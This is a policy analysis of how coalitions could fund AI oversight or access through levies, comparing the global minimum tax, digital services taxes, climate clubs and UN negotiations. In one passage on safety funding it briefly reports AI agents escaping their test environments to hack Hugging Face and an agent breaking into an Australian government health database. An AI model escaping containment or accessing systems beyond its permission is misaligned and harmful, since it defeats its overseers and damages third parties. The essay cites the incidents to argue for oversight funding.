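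Donors that want control can run their own programmes. The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. An official of its export financing office said a year later that just over 10% of the money was in use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The office supports UAE exporters, sometimes by lending to the governments that buy from them. The recipients get data centres and software, and much of the money returns to Emirati companies. The United States or China could set up a similar programme, and a UN fund would then be seeking money from governments that already had what they wanted.

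The evidence from the four funds doesn't show that donor control alone brings in money. Vaccine makers pay without a vote, though WHO consults them. Donors have half the votes in the Multilateral Fund, but they also had a strong interest in what it bought. Control probably matters most when payers get little else in return, and an AI access fund would put rich countries in that position.

### Safety research, oversight or access

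Oversight would cost much less than widening access to AI. The chemical weapons inspectorate's budget is about 3% of the target for the Global Fund for AI, so a small part of a levy meant to fund access could pay for a similar body for AI.

Safety research would be the easiest purpose to defend in principle, and it should be the least objectionable to the United States. Published methods for controlling AI systems help every country, and a grant gives a foreign body no power over a developer. But the United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026, although the panel only assesses evidence and two of its 40 members are American. The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay the only other country against. The American delegate said the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments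 might influence (AP, 2026). A research fund run by a few allied governments would be more likely to get American money than one run by the UN.

Poor countries would have less reason to join such a fund. Most of the researchers able to do the work are in a few rich countries and China, so a levy collected in Dhaka would pay salaries in London or San Francisco.

Two incidents this year have made the case for paying for oversight more concrete. De Mooij describes how AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia has no leading AI developer, so stronger supervision of its own companies would not have prevented the breach.

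It also backed that month's call for states to explore an international institution for frontier AI. Finland and Norway led the call, and the other supporters included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the UAE, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). These countries are the natural members of a levy that pays for inspectors, because they come from several regions and could charge their own customers. But they couldn't send inspectors into a laboratory in California, and President Trump has dismissed AI risks as a "hoax". Until a developer's home country let them in, the inspectors could only test models on sale in member countries and investigate incidents there.

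Access for poorer countries has the most support among governments. Participants at a November summit in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that South Korea's president has proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country is excluded from AI's basic benefits. South Korea is one of the few larger economies that charge the ticket levy, so it may be a more promising donor than most.

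Philosophers have begun to argue that poorer countries are owed such funding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies. Their five arguments rest on human rights, the good that technology could do, the luck of where people are born, the shared growth of knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. They distinguish this entitlement from a right to a say in how a technology is governed, which they think people probably also have.

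Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's human rights argument starts from the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in scientific advances. The argument is strongest when a technology is the only way to meet a basic need, such as a medicine in an epidemic. They accept that most uses of AI do not yet meet that test, but argue that technology is often the best practical way to help even when it isn't the only one. Their example is mobile phones, which supported incomes, education and public health in low-income countries without the conditions attached to much foreign aid.

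The fund could pay for training and small cloud systems in countries without steady electricity, as Guterres suggests for the poorest tier. This partly answers the objection that these countries need a power grid before they need AI. Open models that anyone can download also reduce what the fund would have to buy. A thousand chips would be a poor use of a country's share if it has frequent power cuts, so the regional pools proposed in Barbados make more sense.

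Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that the human rights argument weakens once people's basic needs are met, and that it is unclear whether states or the makers of a technology should bear the duty. On that argument alone, a fund that provides a minimum and then closes is about right, and Guterres proposed something close to this. The argument from shared knowledge seems to go further. If AI systems draw on what all of humanity has learned, people would still have a claim to benefit after their basic needs were met, and a permanent levy would suit that claim better than a one-off collection.

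An access fund would not automatically bring in the states a levy needs. The Multilateral Fund paid China and India because their absence would have undone the treaty. The equivalent states for an AI levy are those where a company might build its next data centre to avoid paying, and many of them are far from the poorest. Suppose a coalition raises 100 units, and each of five such states would gain 8 by staying out. Paying each of them 8 would leave 60 for other uses. Spending the whole 100 on the least developed countries would do more good for people in need, but the five states would stay out.

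Payments encourage hosts to apply the levy only if the payments end when a host stops applying it. Access to a shared pool of chips could be cut off in this way, unlike published safety research, so even governments that care mainly about safety have a practical reason to put some of the money into access. Support from poor countries would also help any plan that needs votes at the UN. In September, Pakistan backed calls to slow frontier AI but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Such governments could see a levy that paid only for inspectors as a way for rich countries to keep control of AI.

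Access spending could appeal to home states for commercial reasons. A fund that bought computing power would buy much of it from American chip makers and cloud companies, and Guterres presents the fund as an investment that opens new markets. But if the United States lent money directly to the buyers, as the UAE does, American companies would get the same sales without the government giving anyone else a vote on the spending.

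## Penalties for staying out: the global minimum tax

Paying reluctant states to join uses up money the levy was meant to raise. A coalition can instead penalize states that stay out. A penalty that works costs the coalition's members little, because once every state has joined, there are none left to penalize.

In the example of 20 states that all pay, a state gains 5.7 by leaving and 5 by staying. If the other 19 put tariffs on its exports and so reduced its gain by 0.8, it would gain only 4.9 by leaving and would do better to stay. Any penalty above 0.7 keeps every state in.

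But the size of the penalty may depend on how many states impose it. Suppose a state saves 0.7 by staying out, and each member's tariff costs it 0.04. A state that faces 18 members would lose 0.72 to tariffs, so it joins, while a state that faces 17 would lose only 0.68 and stays out. The same treaty could therefore keep all 20 states or shrink to four, the number it keeps without tariffs. To avoid the smaller outcome, the states could delay both the levy and the tariffs until 19 of them had ratified. The twentieth would then lose 0.76 by staying out, which is more than it would save. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment were in a similar position, and most groups cooperated once they had a threshold as well as tariffs.

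The penalty also has to exceed what a state would gain by leaving. In the version where two home states pay 10 units each, a state that leaves saves 10 units and loses 3 in benefits, so only a penalty above 7 would keep it in.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015, *Climate Clubs*) estimated how large such penalties would have to be in a treaty on carbon emissions. Members of his club would charge at least an agreed price per tonne of carbon dioxide at home and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejected the more familiar idea of taxing imports by their carbon content, because many emissions come from producing things a country doesn't export. American power stations burn coal, for example, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

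His model divides the world into 15 regions, which are either single countries, such as China, or groups of countries, such as tropical Africa. A region joins if joining raises its income, after counting the cost of cutting emissions, the climate damage it avoids and the effect of the tariffs. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each combination he looked for a coalition that no region or group of regions would gain by changing. The table gives some of the results.

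| Carbon price per tonne | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with members changing |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with members changing |

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins without a tariff. When he ran it without penalties, starting with a coalition of the rich countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the coalition fell apart every time. A small tariff is enough at a low carbon price, but at $100 most regions would rather pay the tariff, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff stays the same.

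He calculates whether the United States would gain by joining at a price of $25, with the other high-income countries already in. Without tariffs, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year more than staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would lose $8.6 billion a year outside the club and gain $35.5 billion inside. But $36.7 billion of the benefit of joining would come from US tariffs on the remaining outsiders, and that income would disappear as they joined. For a nearly complete club, a better measure of the penalty is the $10 billion a year that a 2% tariff would cost the United States if it were the only region outside.

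An AI levy would cost countries much less than a carbon price. The American share of a $3 billion fund would be $660 million on the UN scale. If Nordhaus's figures are roughly right, a tariff of well under 1% would make paying worthwhile, even for a government that saw no value in the fund.

However, the figures assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes that governments rewrite trade law to allow these tariffs and prohibit retaliation. He warns that the method endangers the open trading system and should not be used for "every worthy initiative". An American government that had refused the levy would be unlikely to give up its right to retaliate against countries trying to impose it.

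Iverson (2024) extends the model to let reluctant countries avoid the tariff by charging a fixed fraction of the average carbon price in an inner group. In this model, the stable inner group is the United States and the European Union, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, but only a third as much as would be best. A levy could offer home states a reduced rate in the same way, but an inner group without the United States would have less to threaten them with.

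### Three charges on one company

The closest working example of an agreement that makes refusal costly is the global minimum tax, or Pillar Two. More than 135 states agreed to it in 2021 through the OECD, as part of a reform that also included a plan, now stalled, to move some taxing rights to market states. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million are supposed to pay an effective rate of at least 15% in every country where they operate. No state has to adopt the tax, but every state in the agreement accepts that the others may apply it, as the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains.

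Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country with a 5% tax on profit. It pays €5 million there, €10 million less than the minimum. Three charges, applied in a fixed order, determine who collects the missing €10 million.

The country where the group earned the profit has the first claim. If it has a domestic top-up tax, it collects the €10 million itself and ends up with €15 million.

If that country doesn't collect, the state where the group has its headquarters can bill the parent company for the €10 million. Tax lawyers call this the income inclusion rule.

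If neither state collects the €10 million, the undertaxed profits rule applies as a backstop. Other states that have adopted the rules and where the group does business divide the amount by a formula and collect it from the group's companies on their territory.

| Who applies the rules | Low-tax country gets | Headquarters state gets | Other states get | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €5m | 0 | 0 | €5m |
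| Low-tax country | €15m | 0 | 0 | €15m |
| Headquarters state only | €5m | €10m | 0 | €15m |
| Other states only | €5m | 0 | €10m | €15m |

Once any of the other states applies the rules, the low-tax country can't save the group any money by refusing to apply them. It only decides whether the €10 million goes to its own treasury or to a foreign one. This removes the main reward for undercutting a shared tax, since a company gains nothing by moving its profit to a country that taxes it below the minimum.

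Nordhaus's tariffs would hurt exporters in a country that stayed out, even those with no part in its climate policy. A top-up tax falls on the company that benefited from the low rate, and it raises revenue for the state that enforces it. The low-tax country keeps the revenue it was already collecting but loses its appeal to companies, which may matter more.

However, if no other state applies the rules, the low-tax country does best by keeping its 5% rate and attracting more companies, so some states have to go first. The European Union adopted the tax in 2022 and the United Kingdom in 2023. Because both have many parent companies and large markets, states with low or no corporate taxes then had good reason to follow. Saudi Arabia announced in November 2026 that it would charge a domestic top-up tax from January 2027, and Oman extended its own to its international financial centre, according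 to OECDPillars' *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026).

Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that more than 60 countries and territories had put the minimum tax rules into effect. That is fewer than half of the 147 in the OECD talks. The tax can work without all of them, because a few headquarters states and large markets can tax the profit that a multinational group books anywhere.

### What the tax has raised

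The OECD estimates that the tax raised €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts. It compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it. The companies above the threshold paid higher effective rates, and the OECD (2026) found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment.

In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) of the Cato Institute is less impressed. He points out that in 2023 the OECD expected the tax to raise 9% of corporate tax receipts. He also thinks it is too early to say that investment hasn't suffered. Applying other researchers' estimates to the 1.7-point rise in effective rates, he expects investment to fall by about 8%. One year is certainly too short to judge decisions about factories or data centres, which companies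 plan well in advance. But the 8% is a projection from studies of other taxes, and nobody has yet observed such a fall.

Michel suggests that countries could have achieved much the same result by taxing their own multinationals, without a global system. The largest increases in effective tax rates were among groups whose home country had adopted the parent-company charge. This is a fair point about countries willing to tax their own companies, but a country that worries about putting them at a disadvantage has more reason to act if it knows that others can tax their foreign competitors.

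States can still compete for data centres under the tax. Part of a group's profit is exempt, in proportion to its staff and physical assets in a country. If the exemption covered €20 million of the €100 million in the example, the top-up would be 10% of the remaining €80 million, or €8 million. Since January 2026, states have also been able to offer certain tax incentives for spending or production without triggering a top-up. The normal limit is 5.5% of the group's payroll in the country or of the yearly depreciation of its physical assets there, whichever is larger. A company whose chips and buildings in a country depreciate by €2 billion a year could receive up to €110 million a year in such incentives. Software profit gets much less protection, because a company needs few staff or machines in the country where it books that profit.

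### How the United States got out

President Biden's government supported the minimum tax. President Trump withdrew that support by executive order in January 2025, claiming that the rules allowed "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income", according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

Much of the objection is to the backstop, because it also applies to profit that a group earns in its home country. Suppose an American company earned $10 billion in the United States and paid an effective rate of 8% there after tax credits. If the United States did not collect the missing 7%, foreign governments could collect $700 million from the company's subsidiaries abroad. An exemption covered American companies' domestic profit until the end of 2025.

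Republicans in Congress put a retaliatory tax into their 2025 budget bill. It would have raised American taxes on companies from countries whose taxes Washington considered unfair, including some that had adopted Pillar Two. In June 2025 the G7 countries, including the United States, reached an understanding. According to RSM's *OECD package offers path for US multinational enterprises*, American lawmakers would remove the tax from the bill in return for an arrangement that let the American tax system operate beside the global one.

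The other states in the OECD talks still had to accept the G7's proposal. Some states, including some EU members, were still objecting in December, and the year-end deadline passed without an agreement, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*. The states reached a deal on 5 January 2026.

Under the deal, groups with an American parent can choose to owe nothing under the parent-company charge or the backstop for financial years starting in 2026 or later. They remain fully covered for 2024 and 2025. The exemption is open in principle to any country whose tax system meets certain tests, including a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profit. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the United States was the only country listed as qualifying. Others can apply in 2027 or 2028.

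The domestic top-up still applies to American groups. A state can't exempt them and charge only other countries' companies, because its top-up would then lose its official status. The United States has to credit these top-ups against its own tax, as it does other foreign income taxes. Other governments can therefore still collect the minimum on profit that American companies book in their territory, which is the main thing they kept in the bargain.

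Rebecca Burch, the top US delegate at the OECD talks, described the exemption as recognition that the US already has a minimum tax on global income (EY 2026). That is partly right, but the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for corporate transparency, puts the US minimum on foreign profit at 12.6% to 14% and notes that it pools profit from different countries. Suppose an American group earns €100 million in a country with a 5% tax rate and another €100 million in one with a 25% rate. It pays €30 million in total, or 15%, which is above the US minimum, so it owes no US top-up. Under the country-by-country rules, a European group in the same position would owe another €10 million on its profit in the first country.

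Michel argues that the exemption hasn't weakened the tax much. The estimated rise in effective rates got larger when the OECD left American companies out of its sample, and he takes this to mean that those companies were already paying more. The OECD thinks their temporary exemption in 2024 may also be part of the reason. The revenue evidence so far partly supports him. The OECD now expects the tax to raise $91 billion to $155 billion a year with the exemption, as EY (2026) reported in July, down from its earlier projection of $155 billion to $192 billion.

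The loss of leverage matters more than the loss of revenue. Suppose a low-tax country hosts an American group and a Japanese group, each earning €100 million there and taxed at 5%. With a domestic top-up, the country collects €30 million. If it repeals the top-up, it collects €10 million, Japan collects €10 million from its own group, and the American group keeps up to €10 million, depending on what it owes Washington. The country would have to attract another €400 million of American profit to recover the €20 million it gave up. That is probably enough to deter a country with a mixture of companies from repealing the top-up. A country whose investors are nearly all American would lose less by repealing it, and could offer them a tax saving that other states can no longer cancel.

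The OECD has promised to check by 2029 whether companies are shifting profit to low-tax countries without top-up taxes, or moving their headquarters to benefit from the exemption. Meanwhile, governments are writing the exemption into their laws. The Swedish parliament approved it in November 2026, and the German and Dutch lower houses passed bills that contain it the same month. Mayer Brown argues that prompt adoption also protects foreign companies, because delay could lead Congress to revive the retaliatory tax.

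The minimum tax works well against small states that hope to profit from a low rate, since they have little to threaten in return. The United States, however, could threaten costs larger than the revenue at stake, and it got an exemption before most of the penalties had taken effect. Nordhaus's model does not predict this outcome because it assumes that countries do not retaliate.

A shared AI levy could copy the three charges. If a company moved its data centres to a state without the levy, its headquarters state could collect the same amount, so the company would save nothing by moving. But if the United States and China stayed out, the coalition would need the backstop, which is one of the charges Washington has just freed its companies from.

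### A higher minimum for the most profitable companies

The Windfall Trust proposes raising the minimum over time, perhaps to 25%, for the largest and most profitable multinationals, while each country would still set its own rate for other companies. By its figures, Apple and Google each pay about 15.6% worldwide, so a 15% minimum adds little to their tax. At 25%, a company now paying 15.6% would owe another $9.4 billion on every $100 billion of profit.

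Its guess that the higher rate would bring in at least another $400 billion a year is based on the OECD's old projection for the 15% tax. Scaling the guess down in line with the first year's actual revenue gives roughly $230 billion to $260 billion, even before subtracting what American companies would no longer pay.

The main difficulty is that two of the charges do not apply to American developers. Suppose an American AI company books €1 billion of profit in a country with a 5% tax rate. A domestic top-up would collect €100 million under the present minimum and €200 million under the proposed one. If the country had no top-up, no other state could collect either sum. Raising the minimum would therefore double what an American company could save by booking its profit in such a country.

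The company's competitors could not avoid the tax this way. Alibaba would face the 25% rate through all three charges, as would Mistral if it grew large and profitable enough. Mayer Brown already says the exemption could encourage some foreign groups to move their headquarters to the United States, and widening the gap by ten percentage points would make moving more attractive. A tax meant for the leading AI companies would fall mostly on firms trying to catch up with them.

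The higher rate would also undo the argument for the exemption. Other governments accepted that American taxes amount to a minimum of about 15%. The US federal rate is 21% before credits, so many American groups would fall below a 25% minimum even on their domestic profit. Other states would then have to reopen the deal or keep exempting companies that fell short of the new minimum.

The Windfall Trust acknowledges that the minimum tax now exempts American multinationals. It calls its plan a long-term strategy and argues that a change of government or an economic crisis caused by AI could make it possible. The OECD is due to review the exemption by 2029, the year the next American president takes office, so there may be an opening. Without the United States, though, the plan seems a poor way to tax frontier AI.

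A state acting alone can tax some of the profit of foreign groups. In November 2026 the Polish parliament passed a bill that would raise the tax on large companies' profit from the usual 19% to 22%, including for members of any multinational group covered by Poland's top-up tax. The bill was awaiting the president's decision. It makes no exception for American groups, but it would tax only the profit they book in Poland.

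## Taxing without the home state's consent: digital services taxes

Poland's higher rate would apply only to profit that foreign companies book in Poland, and a company that sells over the internet can arrange to book very little there. Digital services taxes avoid this problem by taxing the revenue that large companies earn from users in a country, whether or not the companies have an office there. Most rates are between 2% and 5%, though Turkey has charged 7.5%, according to PwC's *State of play of DSTs and other similar measures*. Since these aren't taxes on income, governments treat them as falling outside their tax treaties and collect them without the home state's permission.

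France has taxed digital revenue since 2019 and Britain since April 2020.

| | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3% | 2% |
| Worldwide revenue from taxed services | Over €750 million | Over £500 million |
| Revenue from them in the country | Over €25 million | Over £25 million |
| Taxed services | Online advertising, marketplaces, sale of user data | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces |
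| Receipts | About €750 million in 2024 | £944 million in the latest year |

The UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review* sets out the British rules. Lacey (2026), in *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, gives the British receipts, which imply at least £47 billion of taxable revenue. Britain exempts the first £25 million of revenue, so a company that just crosses the threshold owes very little.

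Google responded to the British tax by adding a 2% surcharge to advertisements shown in Britain, and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers, according to Townhall's *Brussels' Spending Ambitions Are No Excuse to Tax American Innovation* (2026), an opinion column against the taxes. Digiday reported that Apple passed the cost to app developers and that only Meta absorbed it. British businesses therefore pay much of a tax aimed at American ones. The column also objects that a 3% tax takes 60% of the profit of a company with a 5% margin. This objection applies to companies that absorb the tax, since a company that passes the cost on keeps most of its profit.

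### The deal the taxes were meant to bring about

Governments presented these taxes as temporary. The European Commission proposed an EU-wide 3% tax in March 2018. Several member states opposed it, and a version that covered only advertising failed a year later. France went ahead by itself, and Britain described its own tax as an interim measure until countries agreed on a global solution. Each national tax left a market state with more revenue if no deal was reached, and gave American companies a reason to want one.

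The deal was Pillar One of the OECD's 2021 agreement. It covered groups with more than €20 billion in worldwide revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where a group had customers would have shared the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that margin, in proportion to its sales in each. In return, they would have abolished their digital services taxes.

Suppose a group earns €30 billion on revenue of €100 billion. Its profit above the 10% margin is €20 billion, and under Pillar One market states could tax €5 billion of that. A country with 4% of the group's sales could tax €200 million and, at a 25% rate, would collect €50 million. A 3% digital services tax on the same sales would collect €120 million. At these rates, a country would collect more under Pillar One only if the group's margin were above 58%. Pillar One would also have covered companies in other industries, such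 as drug makers, so a country could collect less from Google but more overall.

The treaty text that negotiators published in October 2023 needed ratification by at least 30 states holding at least 600 of 999 points. Each state's points depended on how many of the largest corporate groups had their headquarters there. The United States had 486, which left 513 for all the others, so the treaty could not take effect without it. The rule was there because much of the profit in question was American, and companies would have paid tax twice on the same profit if the United States had gone on taxing all of it. But the rule also gave one home state a veto over the reform that market states had wanted most, and American ratification would have needed the votes of 67 senators.

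The negotiators missed their deadlines for signing and ratifying the treaty, and the profit-sharing plan made no progress in 2025, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm. Some governments have since gone back to digital services taxes. Britain's interim tax is in its seventh year.

### Tariffs in reply

The American government has responded to these taxes mostly with Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to impose tariffs on a country whose practices it finds unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. It investigated France in 2019, and by 2021 had concluded that the Austrian, Spanish and British taxes discriminated against American companies. It announced tariffs in these disputes but suspended them before collecting any. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed with Washington on a transitional arrangement while they waited for Pillar One, and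 extended it to June 2024, according to *Understanding Digital Services Taxes*. They kept their taxes in the meantime.

Canada had no such arrangement. It introduced its tax in 2024 and backdated it to 2022, so the first bills covered several years of revenue. In June 2025, days before companies had to pay, President Trump broke off trade talks, and Canada withdrew the tax within two days. India dropped its levy on digital advertising the same year. EY thinks American pressure has probably deterred other countries too.

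Threats against European countries have had less effect so far. Trump warned Britain of a "big tariff" in April 2026 and promised a 100% tariff on French wine unless France gave up its tax. In late June, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, he threatened an immediate 100% tariff on countries with digital services taxes, according to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* instead reported that the threat applied to EU countries planning new taxes. In October, France, Italy, Spain and Austria were still collecting their taxes and faced new Section 301 investigations that could lead to tariffs, according to The Insider, a Russian news site, citing the Financial Times.

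| State | Tax | American pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | Threat of 100% tariff on wine; investigations | Kept |
| Italy, Spain, Austria | 3% to 5% | Investigations | Kept |
| United Kingdom | 2% | Investigation; tariff threat in 2026 | Kept |
| Poland | 3%, planned | Warning from the US ambassador | Still planned in spring 2026 |
| Canada | 3% | Trump broke off trade talks | Withdrawn in June 2025 |
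| India | 6% on advertising | Trade pressure | Withdrawn in 2025 |

Canada's dependence on the American market, which takes roughly three-quarters of its goods exports, explains why it gave way. Its backdated bill probably also made it an easier target than Britain, where companies had been paying the tax for years. Dependence on the American market explains India's decision less well, though India was seeking a trade agreement with Washington at the time. Size doesn't explain who gave way, since India is larger than any of the countries that held out.

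American companies pay only an estimated $2.96 billion a year in digital services taxes worldwide, according to Townhall. A coalition might want about the same amount, $3 billion, from an AI levy. Washington was ready to threaten tariffs on all of a country's exports over its share of the digital services taxes, so a low rate is unlikely to protect an AI levy from retaliation.

### After the Supreme Court ruling

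In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. The ruling left Section 301 in place, but the law firm Hunton explains that the government must investigate, make findings, take public comments and hold a hearing before it can impose tariffs that way. A president who promises an "immediate" 100% tariff now has no obvious way to impose it the same week. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in his dissent that numerous other laws still authorise tariffs, so the ruling may have delayed the threatened tariffs more than it weakened the threats.

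In November the government used the slower route, proposing Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, generally on all their goods, including 15% on the EU's. It cited excess industrial capacity, not digital taxes. Written comments are due on 5 January 2027 and hearings begin on 25 January. A state that adopted an AI levy would probably get months of warning, enough time to negotiate an exemption for its exporters or prepare its own retaliation. The four EU countries already under investigation over digital taxes would get less warning.

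The ruling didn't bring Pillar One back. Talks at the OECD revived after the United States obtained its exemption from the minimum tax, and in May the G7, including the United States, asked for a progress report by the end of the year. Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) reported that the aim was a "shared understanding" of the challenges. On 30 October, five years after the original agreement, the OECD announced that member countries of its tax forum had asked it for a plan to continue the work (Pinner, 2026). The American delegate had already said that AI should be left out of the work. Developing countries also have hopes for a UN protocol on taxing cross-border services, which UN members are negotiating separately.

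### Whether a coalition is harder to veto

Irwin and colleagues accept that the tariff threats are a precedent for what the AI superpowers could do to a token tax. They argue that a coalition would be harder to stop than one country, and their evidence is the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and its AI Act.

Both laws show that American companies will accept costly rules to keep European customers, but they are weaker evidence about a tax, which is harder for the EU to pass. The EU passed both laws by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states with 65% of the population, so an opponent of the GDPR had to win over a large minority of governments to block it. A tax needs the consent of all 27 member states, and Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has long been willing to refuse. The EU has never adopted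 a digital services tax, so there has been none for American threats to overturn. The Commission froze its 2018 proposal to leave room for the OECD talks, and national taxes survived in four member states.

Once an EU tax was in force, the unanimity rule would protect it. Unless the tax had an expiry date, repealing it would also require all 27 governments to agree, and France could block repeal as easily as Ireland can now block adoption. The coalition would therefore be easiest to break up before it adopted the tax. In Canada's case, Washington needed to persuade only one cabinet.

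A smaller group of willing EU members could act first, since EU law lets nine or more adopt a tax together if the others authorise them. But without a deadline or an outside threat, even willing states can bargain indefinitely. Eleven members got permission to tax financial trades under this rule in 2013 and never agreed on the details.

A larger coalition is still exposed to the tariff threat, because adding countries adds exports at risk about as fast as revenue. The EU sells more than €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, and the Commission estimates that the 3% digital tax now under discussion would raise €5.9 billion. An extra tariff of one percentage point on those goods would cost about €5 billion, which would offset most of the revenue if European exporters absorbed it all. American buyers would pay part of the tariff, perhaps most of it, but Trump has threatened a tariff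 of 100%.

Carrying out the threat against a coalition, however, would hurt the United States more. Americans can do without French wine, but a 100% tariff on everything from the EU would cut off drugs and machinery that American hospitals and factories use. A coalition could also retaliate on a scale that France or Canada couldn't manage. Both factors make the largest threats less believable.

The costs would still fall unevenly inside the coalition. By the Commission's estimates, a little under a quarter of the EU tax, or €1.4 billion, would come from Germany. But Germany sells close to a third of the EU goods that go to the United States, so its exporters would bear a larger share of any general tariff. This may be one reason Germany has been more cautious than France.

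### The European tax of 2026

In October, EU officials told the Financial Times that a separate digital tax was unlikely to win support because governments feared retaliation. They were considering a fee on nearly all very large companies instead, which would collect more from the technology giants without singling them out. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed the digital tax after all, as part of the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU would pay 3% of their EU revenue from online advertising, digital intermediation and user data. Costa said the tax was "in no way directed against any particular company or country", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts* (2026).

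Officials had changed their estimate of the risk in between. Republicans did badly in the November congressional elections, and supporters of the tax concluded that Trump had less room for a trade war, according to InfoCom's *Σενάριο για ετήσιο ψηφιακό φόρο 5 δισ. ευρώ στην ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek report that cites Politico. The EU also needs money for its budget, because governments want to limit their own contributions. If a tariff would cost the EU €15 billion a year, the tax pays for itself as long as the chance of that tariff is below about 39%. Nobody can know the chance that precisely, but a modest change in it can lead a government that opposed the tax to support it.

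The United States still objects. It proposed its excess-capacity tariffs on the eve of the leaders' November meeting, and the State Department then told Politico that it opposed any EU-wide digital tax. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark support the proposal. Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Germany had reservations, and Ireland is firmly against it, InfoCom reported. After the meeting, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)), though that support is not unanimous. Leaders will discuss the budget again on 17 December.

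The Commission is also studying whether the tax could cover AI companies, two officials told Politico. The draft mostly leaves them out, because subscriptions and business access to models fall outside the three categories, though a company would owe tax on advertising shown in its chatbot. Existing national taxes have similar gaps. Britain taxes search engines, and its tax office could argue that a chatbot that answers questions from the web counts as one, but the law predates such products.

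Adding AI revenue to the list would be simple, but it would not raise much at first. If developers earned €10 billion a year in the EU, a 3% charge would bring in €300 million, adding about 5% to the €5.9 billion. It would also bring AI, which Washington treats as a strategic industry, into a dispute that already includes Google and Amazon. European governments might reasonably leave AI out until the tax was in force and then extend it, although that could require unanimity again.

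### A levy that developers might accept

In March 2026, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the AI developer Mistral, called in the Financial Times for a revenue-based levy on every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. A central European fund would spend the money on new content and the cultural sector. In exchange, developers would get protection from liability for training their models on publicly available online material. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* does not give the proposed rate.

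The levy differs from a digital services tax because payers would get legal protection they want. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over pirated books, so legal certainty could be worth more to a developer than a levy of a few per cent of its European revenue. A company that valued the exchange would have less reason to ask Washington for tariffs. Mistral would pay too, which weakens the argument that the levy discriminates against foreign companies, though Mensch also presents it as a remedy for European developers' disadvantage against foreign rivals. If EU lawyers classed the levy as a copyright payment rather than a tax, a qualified majority might be enough to pass it, although opponents would surely contest that classification.

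Here the resistance would come from Europeans. Earlier that month the European Parliament had rejected letting developers buy a global licence for training with a flat payment. It wants fair payment for past use and the right for creators to keep their work out of training, but Mensch's fund would not pay individual creators for past use. The fund's money would also stay in Europe's cultural sector. Bangladesh could offer developers the same legal protection, but few of them worry about being sued there, so they would have little reason to pay for it.

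## Where the talks are held and how votes are counted: the shipping charge and the UN tax convention

Bangladesh has little to offer an AI developer, but in most United Nations bodies its vote counts as much as that of the United States. Developing countries have a majority in these bodies, so they would rather discuss shared charges there than leave them to a few rich governments. How much they can win depends on each body's voting rules and on how outvoted governments respond. Two recent negotiations, on a charge for ships' emissions and on a tax convention, have tested this.

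### What the island states wanted

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London, sets safety and pollution rules for ships, which produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Pacific island states, which stand to lose land to rising seas, asked the IMO for a levy of $150 on every tonne a ship emitted, so a ship that emitted 10,000 tonnes a year would have paid $1.5 million. The islands wanted much of the money to go to vulnerable countries.

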